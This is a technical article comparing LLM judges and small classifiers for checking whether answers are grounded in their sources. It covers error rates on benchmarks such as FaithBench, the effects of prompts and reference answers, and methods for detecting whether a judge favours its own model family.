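| Frontier model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

The balanced accuracies are within two points, but the decision models accept about a third of the unsupported claims and the frontier model accepts a fifth. That difference is large for screening answers before readers see them, and it is not visible in the leaderboard's averages. All three used a cut-off of 0.5. A user could raise the cut-off for the decision models so that they accept fewer unsupported claims, but they would also reject more supported ones.

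The decision models also did worse on long sources. Model A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on sources of 800 words or more. The two groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length may not be the only cause.

### HHEM and the hard cases in FaithBench

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, makes one of the most widely used checkers. The open version of its Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters. Vectara has used it to rank more than 130 language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements.

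*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM on four datasets. The hardest is FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each summarized by ten different language models. Its makers chose articles with summaries that existing checkers had disagreed about. The table gives balanced accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing. For whole summaries, the prompted models' scores come from whichever of two prompts gave the higher average, which inflates the scores slightly.

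| Judge | Four datasets, whole summary | FaithBench, whole summary | Four datasets, claim by claim | FaithBench, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | 65.8% | 52.6% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (355M) | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.8% | 61.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 73.5% | 55.7% | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 65.7% | 53.4% | 65.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 74.4% | 66.6% | 72.3% | 58.9% |
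| GPT-4o, prompted | 77.4% | 62.5% | 73.0% | 65.3% |

On average, HHEM does as well on whole summaries as a prompted model more than sixty times its size, and Bespoke-MiniCheck does much better than a prompted model of the same size. So training for the task helps small models, though GPT-4o still does better than all of them.

HHEM scored only 52.6% on FaithBench, but the test puts it at a disadvantage because the articles were chosen using disagreements among a set of checkers that included HHEM. The two MiniCheck models weren't used in the selection and still scored only about 55%, so the selection can't fully explain HHEM's low score.

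HHEM's score rose to 66.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's, when it judged each claim separately. But Llama-3.3-70B split the text into claims, and running a 70-billion-parameter model first removes most of the saving from using a 110-million-parameter checker.

These scores also exclude 84 of FaithBench's 750 summaries, which annotators marked "benign" because they included a statement that was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening date. Tamber and colleagues considered these summaries ambiguous, but a judge should fail them by the definition of grounding. Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives a large model labelled summaries of the same article as examples.

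HHEM's weakness on hard cases makes Vectara's rankings difficult to interpret. In the October 2026 table that Hobbs and Hinson cite, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6%. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, all had higher rates, between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models may add more unsupported detail, or they may phrase supported statements in ways that HHEM wrongly rejects, and the ranking alone can't show which.

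### Checking whether a passage can answer a question

*Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) is often cited in favour of tiny grounding models, but its encoders were trained to decide whether a document contains enough information to answer a query. (An encoder, such as RoBERTa, turns text into numbers for classification, while a decoder, such as GPT-4o, generates text.) This check runs before any answer exists, so it can't catch errors in the answer. If a page gives the tower's height as 330 metres, the encoder should accept the question "How tall is it?", even if the generator then answers 300.

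On SQuAD 2.0, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about short passages, RoBERTa-large reached 90.2% accuracy after training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.9% with only a prompt and 91.1% after training, and GPT-4o scored 95.5% with a prompt. On questions about news articles, RoBERTa-large scored 88.5% and GPT-4o 98.1%. RoBERTa-large therefore made about twice as many errors as GPT-4o on SQuAD 2.0 and six times as many on the news questions, although Abbes and colleagues describe the encoders' accuracy as comparable to that of the best large models.

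The paper puts the saving in running costs at up to 1,000-fold, but its figures for computation show a smaller gap among the models whose size is public. RoBERTa-large needs about a fifteenth of the computation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the lightest encoders need about a fiftieth. These encoders are still a cheap way to stop a system from attempting questions its documents can't answer, but the system also needs a grounding judge for the answers it gives.

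### Tuning a small model on human scores

Developers can also train a small general model on their own labels. In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) tuned Qwen3-1.7B on experts' scores for answers to 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Seven small models had answered each question from a passage on the service's website, and each answer had two sets of human scores on six criteria. The tuned model's agreement with the human scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5-mini, the best of the prompted GPT models.

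This is weak evidence about grounding because accuracy is the only one of the six criteria close to it, and the published alpha combines accuracy with qualities such as clarity and conciseness. The tuned model also had an advantage over the prompted models because it could learn from examples how these raters used the scale from −2 to 2.

Another problem is that variants of the same answer could be in both the training and test sets, because Wang and Lee split the data after making extra examples by rewording the instructions and reordering the parts of the prompt. The versions they trained without the extra examples avoid this problem, and the best of these had an alpha of 0.44. That is probably a better estimate of the gain, though answers to the same question could still be in both sets.

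*ThinknCheck* trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 24,100 grounding examples from LLM-AggreFact's development data. The researchers kept only examples on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label, which removed about 21% of them. This probably filtered out many wrong labels, but also hard claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, which are the ones a grounding judge most needs to learn from.

### Choosing between a classifier and a prompted model

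Classifiers are now cheaper only at high volume. MiniCheck's 24 cents covers about 18 minutes on a graphics card rented at 80 cents an hour. Keeping that card running all day would cost $19.20, enough for about 48,000 judgments from Haiku 5.5. Haiku would therefore be cheaper for checking a few thousand answers a day as they arrive, while MiniCheck would be much cheaper for checking millions in one batch.

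Speed is a stronger argument for small models when a user is waiting. MiniCheck's costs imply that it can check about 12 claims a second on one GPU. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that the decision model Jev has a median response time of 0.15 seconds. They found that it came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but was further behind when the judge had to derive it, as in mathematics and logic.

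A downloaded classifier also stays the same, so its error rates change only if the texts it checks change. A provider can change or withdraw a hosted model, and the user then has to measure error rates again.

Classifiers usually come from a different developer than the model they grade, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to favour Claude's or GPT's answers. But GPT-4 wrote and labelled much of MiniCheck's training data, so anyone who grades GPT answers with MiniCheck should still test whether it favours them.

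A user who wants fewer false acceptances can try raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. But Tang and colleagues note that most checkers give scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold alter few verdicts. Tuning it separately for each dataset improved their results only slightly, and it requires labelled claims from every new kind of text.

Unfamiliar text is the biggest risk. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that specialised judge models should be used only within their specialisation. MiniCheck was trained only on short English passages, so its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it would handle German contracts or hour-long call transcripts. Decision models have a broader range, but Laskar and colleagues found that 9-billion-parameter ones did badly on call transcripts, even though a model of that size is close to the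 top of LLM-AggreFact. Anyone who has labelled 500 claims to test Haiku can test a classifier on the same claims for about a cent.

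## Prompts, reference answers and labelled examples

A trained classifier takes no instructions, but a prompted judge's error rates can change a great deal with its prompt. Tamber and colleagues had several models judge whole summaries with two different prompts. With the first prompt, going from Qwen2.5-7B to a version about ten times as large raised average balanced accuracy from 60.9% to 67.4%. Switching the larger version to the second prompt raised it by slightly more, to 75.3%. GPT-4o scored about the same with both prompts (76.6% and 77.4%), so a test on GPT-4o alone would not have shown the effect.

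### Seven prompts for the same answers

The first of those prompts comes from a test that Jacovi and colleagues published in January 2025. They had three judges grade the same 402 long answers with seven prompt templates and compared the verdicts with human labels. The judges are long out of date, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a suite in which FACTS Grounding is now one of four benchmarks. The test is still useful because it varies the prompt while keeping the model and the answers the same.

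Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate. An asterisk marks the template the researchers chose for that judge.

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 89% / 1% | 94% / 1% | 98% / 1% |
| One verdict on the whole answer | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Label each sentence, then give a verdict | 45% / 11%* | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
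| Judge each span of text separately | 21% / 22% | 79% / 10% | 65% / 10% |
| Label each sentence and quote evidence | 47% / 31% | 69% / 4% | 53% / 12% |
| The same, with stricter instructions | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5%* | 32% / 17%* |
| The stricter version, plus a second check of each quotation | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

With the SimpleQA template, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 84% but accepted 98% of the ungrounded answers. The published rates imply that there were 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded answers (406 in all, slightly more than the stated total). On those counts, GPT-4o rejected only one ungrounded answer, and accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 84.7%.

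Even with the chosen templates, the judge models accepted 32% to 56% of the ungrounded answers as grounded. With 62 such answers, the margin of error is about 12 points. The true rates are probably a little higher, because the researchers picked the best of seven templates using the same answers that produced these figures.

The choice of prompt template also depends on the metric. Jacovi and colleagues picked the template with the highest macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. For Claude, that template labelled each sentence in one response. Judging each span separately would have made 38 more false rejections but 15 fewer false acceptances, and its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for the chosen template. It would therefore have been better for a user who wants to keep ungrounded answers from readers.

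### Why quoting evidence helped some judges and harmed others

A judge that gives a single verdict on a long answer can accept it because most of it looks right. A judge that has to label every sentence and quote the evidence is less likely to miss one unsupported sentence. The stricter quoting template cut false acceptance by about 60 points for GPT-4o and 40 for Gemini and Claude, compared with one overall verdict.

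The rise in false rejections varied much more, from one point for Gemini to 16 for GPT-4o and 29 for Claude. Jacovi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one likely cause is that errors on single sentences accumulate. If each grounded answer had ten sentences and the errors were independent, Claude's false rejection rate of 35% would correspond to wrongly rejecting about 4.3% of supported sentences, and GPT-4o's 17% to about 1.9%. Claude had also been the least lenient of the three when giving a single verdict per answer, so telling it to be strict could help less.

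The stricter of the two quoting templates lowered false acceptance by 13 to 21 points and raised false rejection by only 1 to 6. Both templates ask for a label and a reason for each sentence. The stricter one adds instructions to require that a quotation support the entire sentence, to use outside knowledge only if it is trivial, and to count doubtful sentences as unsupported. It also adds an example of an unsupported sentence. The test doesn't separate the effects of these additions.

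The second check was too strict for most uses. In that step, the judge saw only the sentence and its quotation, not the full document. If the quotation was "It closed after nine years", the judge could not know which factory had closed. Incomplete quotations may explain why this template wrongly rejected up to 49% of the grounded answers.

Quoting should do less harm when the judge grades one claim at a time, because the verdict doesn't depend on other sentences that the judge might wrongly reject. But nobody appears to have tested the seven templates on single claims, so a user would have to check this.

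### Longer instructions

More detailed prompts can change which errors a judge makes without changing how many it makes. In the exam-marking test described earlier, Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran all 60 combinations of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges had the correct answers and mostly supplied the gold labels themselves.

With the shortest prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 96.0% of all 600 answers and Sonnet 5 on 96.2%. The scores of 94.8% and 96.8% given earlier cover only the 124 answers on which at least 90% of the combinations, but not all of them, agreed. Most of Sonnet's errors in that subset were correct answers that it failed, but over all 600 answers, most of both models' errors were wrong answers that they passed.

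Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, which is different from a false acceptance rate. On the near-agreement answers, the model Kimi K3 made one error in 248 verdicts with the shortest prompt. That error was a false acceptance, so Kimi K3's leniency was 100%. Counts are easier to interpret. The counts below combine both levels of reasoning effort, so each Claude model gave 1,200 verdicts per prompt.

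| Judge | Short prompt: wrongly passed / wrongly failed | Long prompt: wrongly passed / wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 / 16 | 18 / 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 / 12 | 30 / 10 |
| All ten models | 330 / 76 | 249 / 226 |

The long prompt nearly halved Haiku's false acceptances and increased its false rejections by more than half, while Sonnet's changed little. Across all ten models, false acceptances fell by a quarter and false rejections tripled. On average, changing the prompt shifted leniency by 18 points and changing the model shifted it by 23, so the two choices had similar effects on whether judges erred towards accepting or rejecting.

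The reason may be the long prompt's instructions rather than its length. Besides giving 14 worked examples, it tells the judge to check the reasoning and to fail an answer that contains one critical error, even if the final result looks plausible. A judge following that rule could fail an answer with the right result and bad reasoning, and the researchers would count that verdict as an error if most other combinations had passed the answer. The ambiguous relevance prompt in the PwC test raises the same problem. Before comparing prompts, a user should decide what counts as a failure and write that rule into both the prompts and the labelling instructions.

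Reasoning effort hardly affected accuracy here. Average accuracy was 96.5% at the default setting and 96.4% at the low one, and for Haiku it was 96.5% and 96.1%. This is some reason to try the low setting on Haiku 5.5, where reasoning adds to the cost, but a judge that must combine facts from different pages may need more reasoning.

The rating scale can also affect the result. In a separate part of the study, judges rated how toxic or positive sentences were. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. Haiku ranked among the top three judges of sentiment on seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on a scale from 0 to 100. These tasks are very different from grading grounding, but the results are a good reason to prefer a yes-or-no verdict where one is enough.

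Small open models may not benefit from detailed prompts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* reports that extra guidance, such as examples of the judging process, helped most models with at least 14 billion parameters but didn't help most smaller ones. Smaller models can also be less consistent when the prompt's wording changes. In *JudgeSense* (2026), Mistral Small and Magistral Small scored 0.82 and 0.80 for this consistency on factuality verdicts, compared with 0.95 for Llama-3.3-70B.

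### Reference answers

A judge may also do better if it receives a reference answer, an answer to the same question that is meant to be correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 questions and worked answers written by finance professionals, plus 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Human annotators marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models judged the same answers.

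The judges graded with no reference answer, with one they had written, or with one written by a person. The table shows their kappa with the human annotators when grading single answers, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Judge knew the answer: none / own / human reference | Judge got it wrong: none / own / human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.16 / 0.13 / 0.81 |
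| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.21 / 0.56 |

GPT-4o was almost useless for marking other models' answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. Writing its own reference answer didn't help, presumably because the reference repeated its mistake. With a human reference, Qwen2.5-7B had a higher kappa, both on questions it could answer and on those it couldn't, than GPT-4o had on either group without one. These groups differ between judges because each model got different questions wrong, but Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen also did better on the same set of answers.

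A reference can help judges even if a model wrote it, but it has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. Kappa was 0.46 without any reference and 0.21 with human-written references that the researchers had edited to be wrong. Faulty references can be common in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

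When grading grounding, the judge already has a reference because it receives the source. Checking whether a page gives a company's lease expense as $7,875, for example, does not require accounting knowledge. This may be one reason small judges can do nearly as well as large ones on citations, but the advantage depends on the judge receiving the right text.

The advantage also shrinks when the judge has to derive a claim from the source rather than find it stated there. One finance question describes a two-year lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. A claim that the annual expense is $10,500 follows from those figures, but the judge has to add the payments and divide by two. A worked reference answer could help a small judge with this, as it did in the experiment.

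A reference answer can't replace the source. Suppose the reference says only that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, while the source also gives its opening date. A judge that compares an answer with the reference might reject a grounded statement about the date. It could also accept a correct statement that appears in the reference but not in the source.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges sometimes identified a deliberately wrong reference as wrong and graded the answer from their own knowledge instead. This is sensible when grading correctness but harmful when grading grounding, because a judge that overrides a misprinted source will fail a claim that the source supports. The prompt should therefore tell the judge to follow the source.

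### Labelled mistakes from the same source

A user can show the judge mistakes that people have found in other answers, instead of supplying a correct answer. Tamber and colleagues do this in FaithJudge, using the summaries in FaithBench. When the model judges one of an article's ten summaries, it receives the other nine with human annotations that show the problem passages, the relevant parts of the article and how serious each problem is.

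The table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench. The first two columns cover the two ordinary prompts compared at the start of this section's Qwen tests.

 The first is the stricter FACTS template, and the second asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Judge | FACTS template | Step-by-step prompt | With labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6% | 53.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
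| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 58.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 58.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 63.3% | 84.0% |

With the labelled summaries, Qwen2.5-7B did better than any of the larger models did without them. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, did no better with the summaries than with the FACTS template. So some small models can use examples, but a user has to test whether a particular one can.

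The labelled examples also helped outside FaithBench, raising o3-mini's balanced accuracy by 4 to 10 points over the FACTS template on three other sets of responses (summaries, answers to questions, and business descriptions written from data). Adding more examples mainly helped the judge catch more unsupported text, but also slightly increased false rejections.

Even when given examples, o3-mini wrongly passed 74 of 396 summaries with serious errors (19%) and wrongly failed 27 of 203 consistent summaries (13%). It also passed 50 of the 84 "benign" summaries. If those 84 count as unsupported, its false acceptance rate rises from 19% to 26%.

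FaithJudge suits a benchmark in which many models answer from the same documents. It is much less useful for a system that receives a new document with every request, because nobody has labelled answers based on that document. Some of the gain may also come from different models making the same mistake about an article, because the judge can detect one instance from the label on another. This would not help it with an unfamiliar source. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which runs a leaderboard based on the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

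### When a tuned prompt stops working

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, show why a tuned prompt needs testing on held-out labels. Their generators turned short lists of facts into sentences, and judges rated each text's faithfulness to its list from 1 to 5. The researchers labelled 540 texts and revised the prompt until one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, matched the labels better. They then tested the finished prompt on 108 other texts. The table gives weighted kappa with the human ratings, counting a two-point miss as four times as bad as a one-point miss.

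| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, got much worse. Kochelka and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, which is the most natural explanation. Part of the fall could be chance, since 108 texts is a small sample. Random variation between runs probably explains little of it, because repeating the same prompt on the tuning texts changed DeepSeek's kappa by only about 0.02.

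The choice of judge changed the study's main result. Some of the lists contained deliberately false facts, and the study tested whether generators were less faithful to those. Kimi rated texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones, while DeepSeek rated them 0.18 points lower, a difference more than three times as large.

Telling the judge more about the input did not help either. When the researchers added a line saying whether the facts were true, altered or invented, DeepSeek became more lenient and its kappa on the tuning texts fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's ratings hardly changed. Each addition to a prompt therefore needs testing, even if it seems helpful.

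### A short grounding prompt

The prompt below is for checking one claim against one source. Each line addresses a problem that appeared in the tests.

| Line of the prompt | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "Decide whether the source supports every part of this claim." | With one verdict for a whole answer, GPT-4o accepted 94% of ungrounded answers. Asking only about support also avoids the confusion over relevance in the PwC test. |
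| "Follow the source even if you think it is wrong, and do not fill gaps from memory." | Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule references they believed to be wrong. |
| "Quote all the passages needed to support the claim. Several passages may support it together." | Quoting evidence reduced false acceptance, but checking sentences against quotations alone led to many false rejections. |
| "If any part lacks clear support, the claim is unsupported." | The stricter FACTS template accepted 13 to 21 points fewer ungrounded answers than the looser one. |
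| "Finish with one word: supported or unsupported." | Changing the rating scale can change a judge's scores and its rank among other judges. |

Nobody has published error rates for this exact wording. The fourth line is the first to reconsider if the judge rejects too many supported claims, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the stricter template. Two or three labelled examples, including a true claim that the source doesn't support, can follow the last line, but a small judge may do just as well without them.

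## Testing whether a judge favours its own model family

Suppose Claude Haiku passes 90% of the claims written by a larger Claude model and 80% of those written by a GPT model. Haiku may favour its own family, or the Claude model may write better-grounded answers. Grading more claims would make both pass rates more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Getting the opposite ranking from a GPT judge wouldn't settle the question, since either judge could be biased.

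### Comparing judges on the same generator

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by comparing judges instead of generators. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family chose the better answer in every pair. The judges saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text, so the study measures family preference, not self-preference.

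An answer scores 1 if the judge picks it both times, 0 if the judge never picks it, and 0.5 if the choice changes with the order. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average score that judge *j* gives to answers from family *c*. It has four parts:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = *m* + *a*(*j*) + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

*m* is the overall average, *a* is how lenient the judge is overall, and *b* is the quality of the generator's answers, as rated by the judges on average. *g* is the part of this judge's score for this generator that the other terms don't predict. Family preference is *g*(*f*, *f*), where judge and generator both come from family *f*. By definition, *b* sums to zero across the four families, and *g* sums to zero across each judge's row and each generator's column.

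The obvious test stays within one judge's row. It takes the judge's score for its own family and subtracts its average score for the other three:

row difference = 4/3 × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)]

The 4/3 appears because the other three values of *b* must average −*b*(*f*)/3, and likewise for *g*. The judge's leniency cancels out, but the quality of its family's answers still affects the result. A judge from a strong family will therefore look biased, and a real bias can go unnoticed when the family is weak.

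The better test stays within one generator's column. It takes the same score and subtracts the average that the other three judges give to the same answers:

column difference = 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*)

Now *b*(*f*) is in every term and cancels. Generosity also cancels, but only because each judge splits exactly one point between the two answers in a pair. A grounding judge that passes or fails single claims has no fixed total, so a user has to correct for its generosity in another way.

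| Family | Score from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Column difference (points) | Row difference (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 0 |

The families are in order of ability, as estimated from all the judges' choices. The Yi judge was generous to its own family, giving half the points to the weakest answers, but its row difference makes it look perfectly fair. The same measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased. The row differences correlate strongly with ability (0.95), and the column differences only weakly (−0.24). After the correction, every family gets more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Llama's increase is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 6.0.

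Small judges did not stand out. The average lift was 6.7 points in the main test and 4.6 for judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Awuni and colleagues reran those small judges at higher numerical precision on about a third of the prompts, and their average lift was 6.6 points.

### The check against human labels

Three researchers also labelled 400 of the answer pairs without knowing which models had written them. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of the three under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. A regression on 248 of these pairs gave a same-family coefficient of 0.370 log-odds. Adding the human preference as a control for quality raised it slightly, to 0.382. The coefficient should have shrunk if the judges had favoured their own families only because those answers were better.

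This check is weaker than it looks, because the design had already balanced answer quality. All four judges graded every pair, so when people preferred Qwen's answer to Yi's, the better answer came from the Qwen judge's own family and the worse one from the Yi judge's. Own-family answers were therefore no better than others on average, and controlling for the human preference label could hardly have changed the result.

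The column difference shows only that the judges disagree. The Yi judge may be too generous to Yi, or the other three may be too harsh on it. Finding out which requires comparing each judge's verdicts with trusted ones.

The study's task also differs from grading grounding, because the judges chose the answer they preferred overall, which leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a page supports a claim. All the models were open and are now old. The judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed (79% for Gemma). Each changed choice counts as a tie, which probably makes the lifts look smaller than they would be with steadier judges. This order effect doesn't arise when a judge reads one claim at a time.

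### Subtracting gold judgments

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare a judge's preferences directly with trusted "gold" judgments. Their DBG score (from "difference", "biased" and "gold") is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment prefers that answer. A score above zero suggests self-preference.

In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B's answers were better than Llama-3.1-70B's 54.5% of the time, according to the gold judgment. The Qwen judge preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, underrating them by 2.2 points. The Llama judge preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, overrating its own by 4.5 points. Comparing the two judges without the gold judgment would suggest that Qwen favoured its own answers by 2.3 points.

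Even so, Llama's 4.5 points may not be favouritism. A judge that chose at random would prefer each model's answers half the time, so random mistakes pull any judge's figures towards 50%, and a weak model that usually loses will seem to overrate itself. This could explain why the DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and only 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference.

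Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation with a control. In cases where a judge's own answer was worse than its competitor's, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, its mistake doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, including the DBG experiments, the control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference on average.

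The smallest Qwen model gave about 50% of its vote to its own inferior answers and the same share to other models' inferior answers, so it judged poorly but did not favour itself. The 32-billion-parameter version gave 22% to its own inferior answers and about 10% to other models', so some self-preference remained. On these prompts, the larger Qwen models were more biased, the opposite of what the DBG scores suggested.

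The gold judgments also contain errors. Chen and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which matched human choices on 74 of 100 pairs. The vote gave one model a win rate of 66%, compared with 63% from human judges. A three-point error would be larger than many of the scores, including the 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

### A regression with human scores

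The method in Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, suits judges that grade one answer at a time. It predicts the judge's rating from a human rating of the same answer, and then looks for anything extra that goes to the judge's own family:

judge's rating = constant + leniency + *β* × human rating + *γ* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *λ* (if another model in its family did) + an adjustment for the quality being rated + error

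Leniency and *β* vary by judge, so the model accounts for judges that score generously and judges whose scores barely change with quality. The coefficient *γ* measures self-preference and *λ* measures family preference. If leniency is zero, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge would give its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and rate all 5,364 answers on six qualities, including faithfulness to the input. Three people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher ratings than the human scores warranted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, the weaker Claude models, showed almost no self-preference. But Claude and GPT judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

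That combination matters to anyone who uses Haiku to grade a larger Claude model. A test in which Haiku grades its own answers could show no bias even if Haiku favours larger Claude models. But the study didn't include Haiku, and its newest Claude model dates from 2024.

The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But average ratings were mostly between 0.9 and 1, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

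For faithfulness, most judges showed little or no preference for their own answers. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, and Llama 3 8B rated its own too harshly. These results deserve less weight than the overall ones because the human ratings of faithfulness were unreliable. All three raters agreed on 83% of the answers, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, which means they rarely agreed on which answers fell short. The judges' instructions also allowed outside knowledge when the task didn't call for a source, so "faithful" was a looser standard than grounding.

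Noisy human ratings can also create a false family preference. If the ratings miss part of the real difference in quality between two models, the rest ends up in *γ* and *λ*. The same happens if a judge gives higher scores for a feature that people don't care about and that is common in its family's answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked answer length, which made almost no difference, but they couldn't check every feature of style.

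### Self-recognition

One proposed reason that a judge favours its own family is that it recognises its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models which of two news summaries they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on up to 500 examples of this task, which raised their accuracy above 90%. As a model got better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them increased roughly linearly.

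Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries, fell on the same line. This makes it less likely that a side effect of the training caused the pattern. But the pattern is still a correlation, as Panickssery and colleagues point out.

Newer models do badly at a harder version of the task. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten models one text at a time and asked which of the ten had written it. Accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written 40% of the texts. Most models never named themselves.

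A judge could still respond differently to its own text without being able to name the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model predicts the next word with more certainty when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's. This held even when all the models were told to write as a pirate.

However, self-recognition does not easily explain family preference. The judges in the four-family study never received their own text, so they would have to mistake the output of another model in their family for their own.

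### Familiarity

The other proposed cause is that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared how models and people chose between chatbot answers. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At the same perplexity, most were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. The researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges they measured.

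This explanation extends to families, since related models assign high probability to similar text. In the four-family study, judges gave each token in a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This result doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Good answers may be both easier to predict and more deserving of support, and adding any variable to this kind of regression can shift the coefficients. The measure also used only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would vary the text's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

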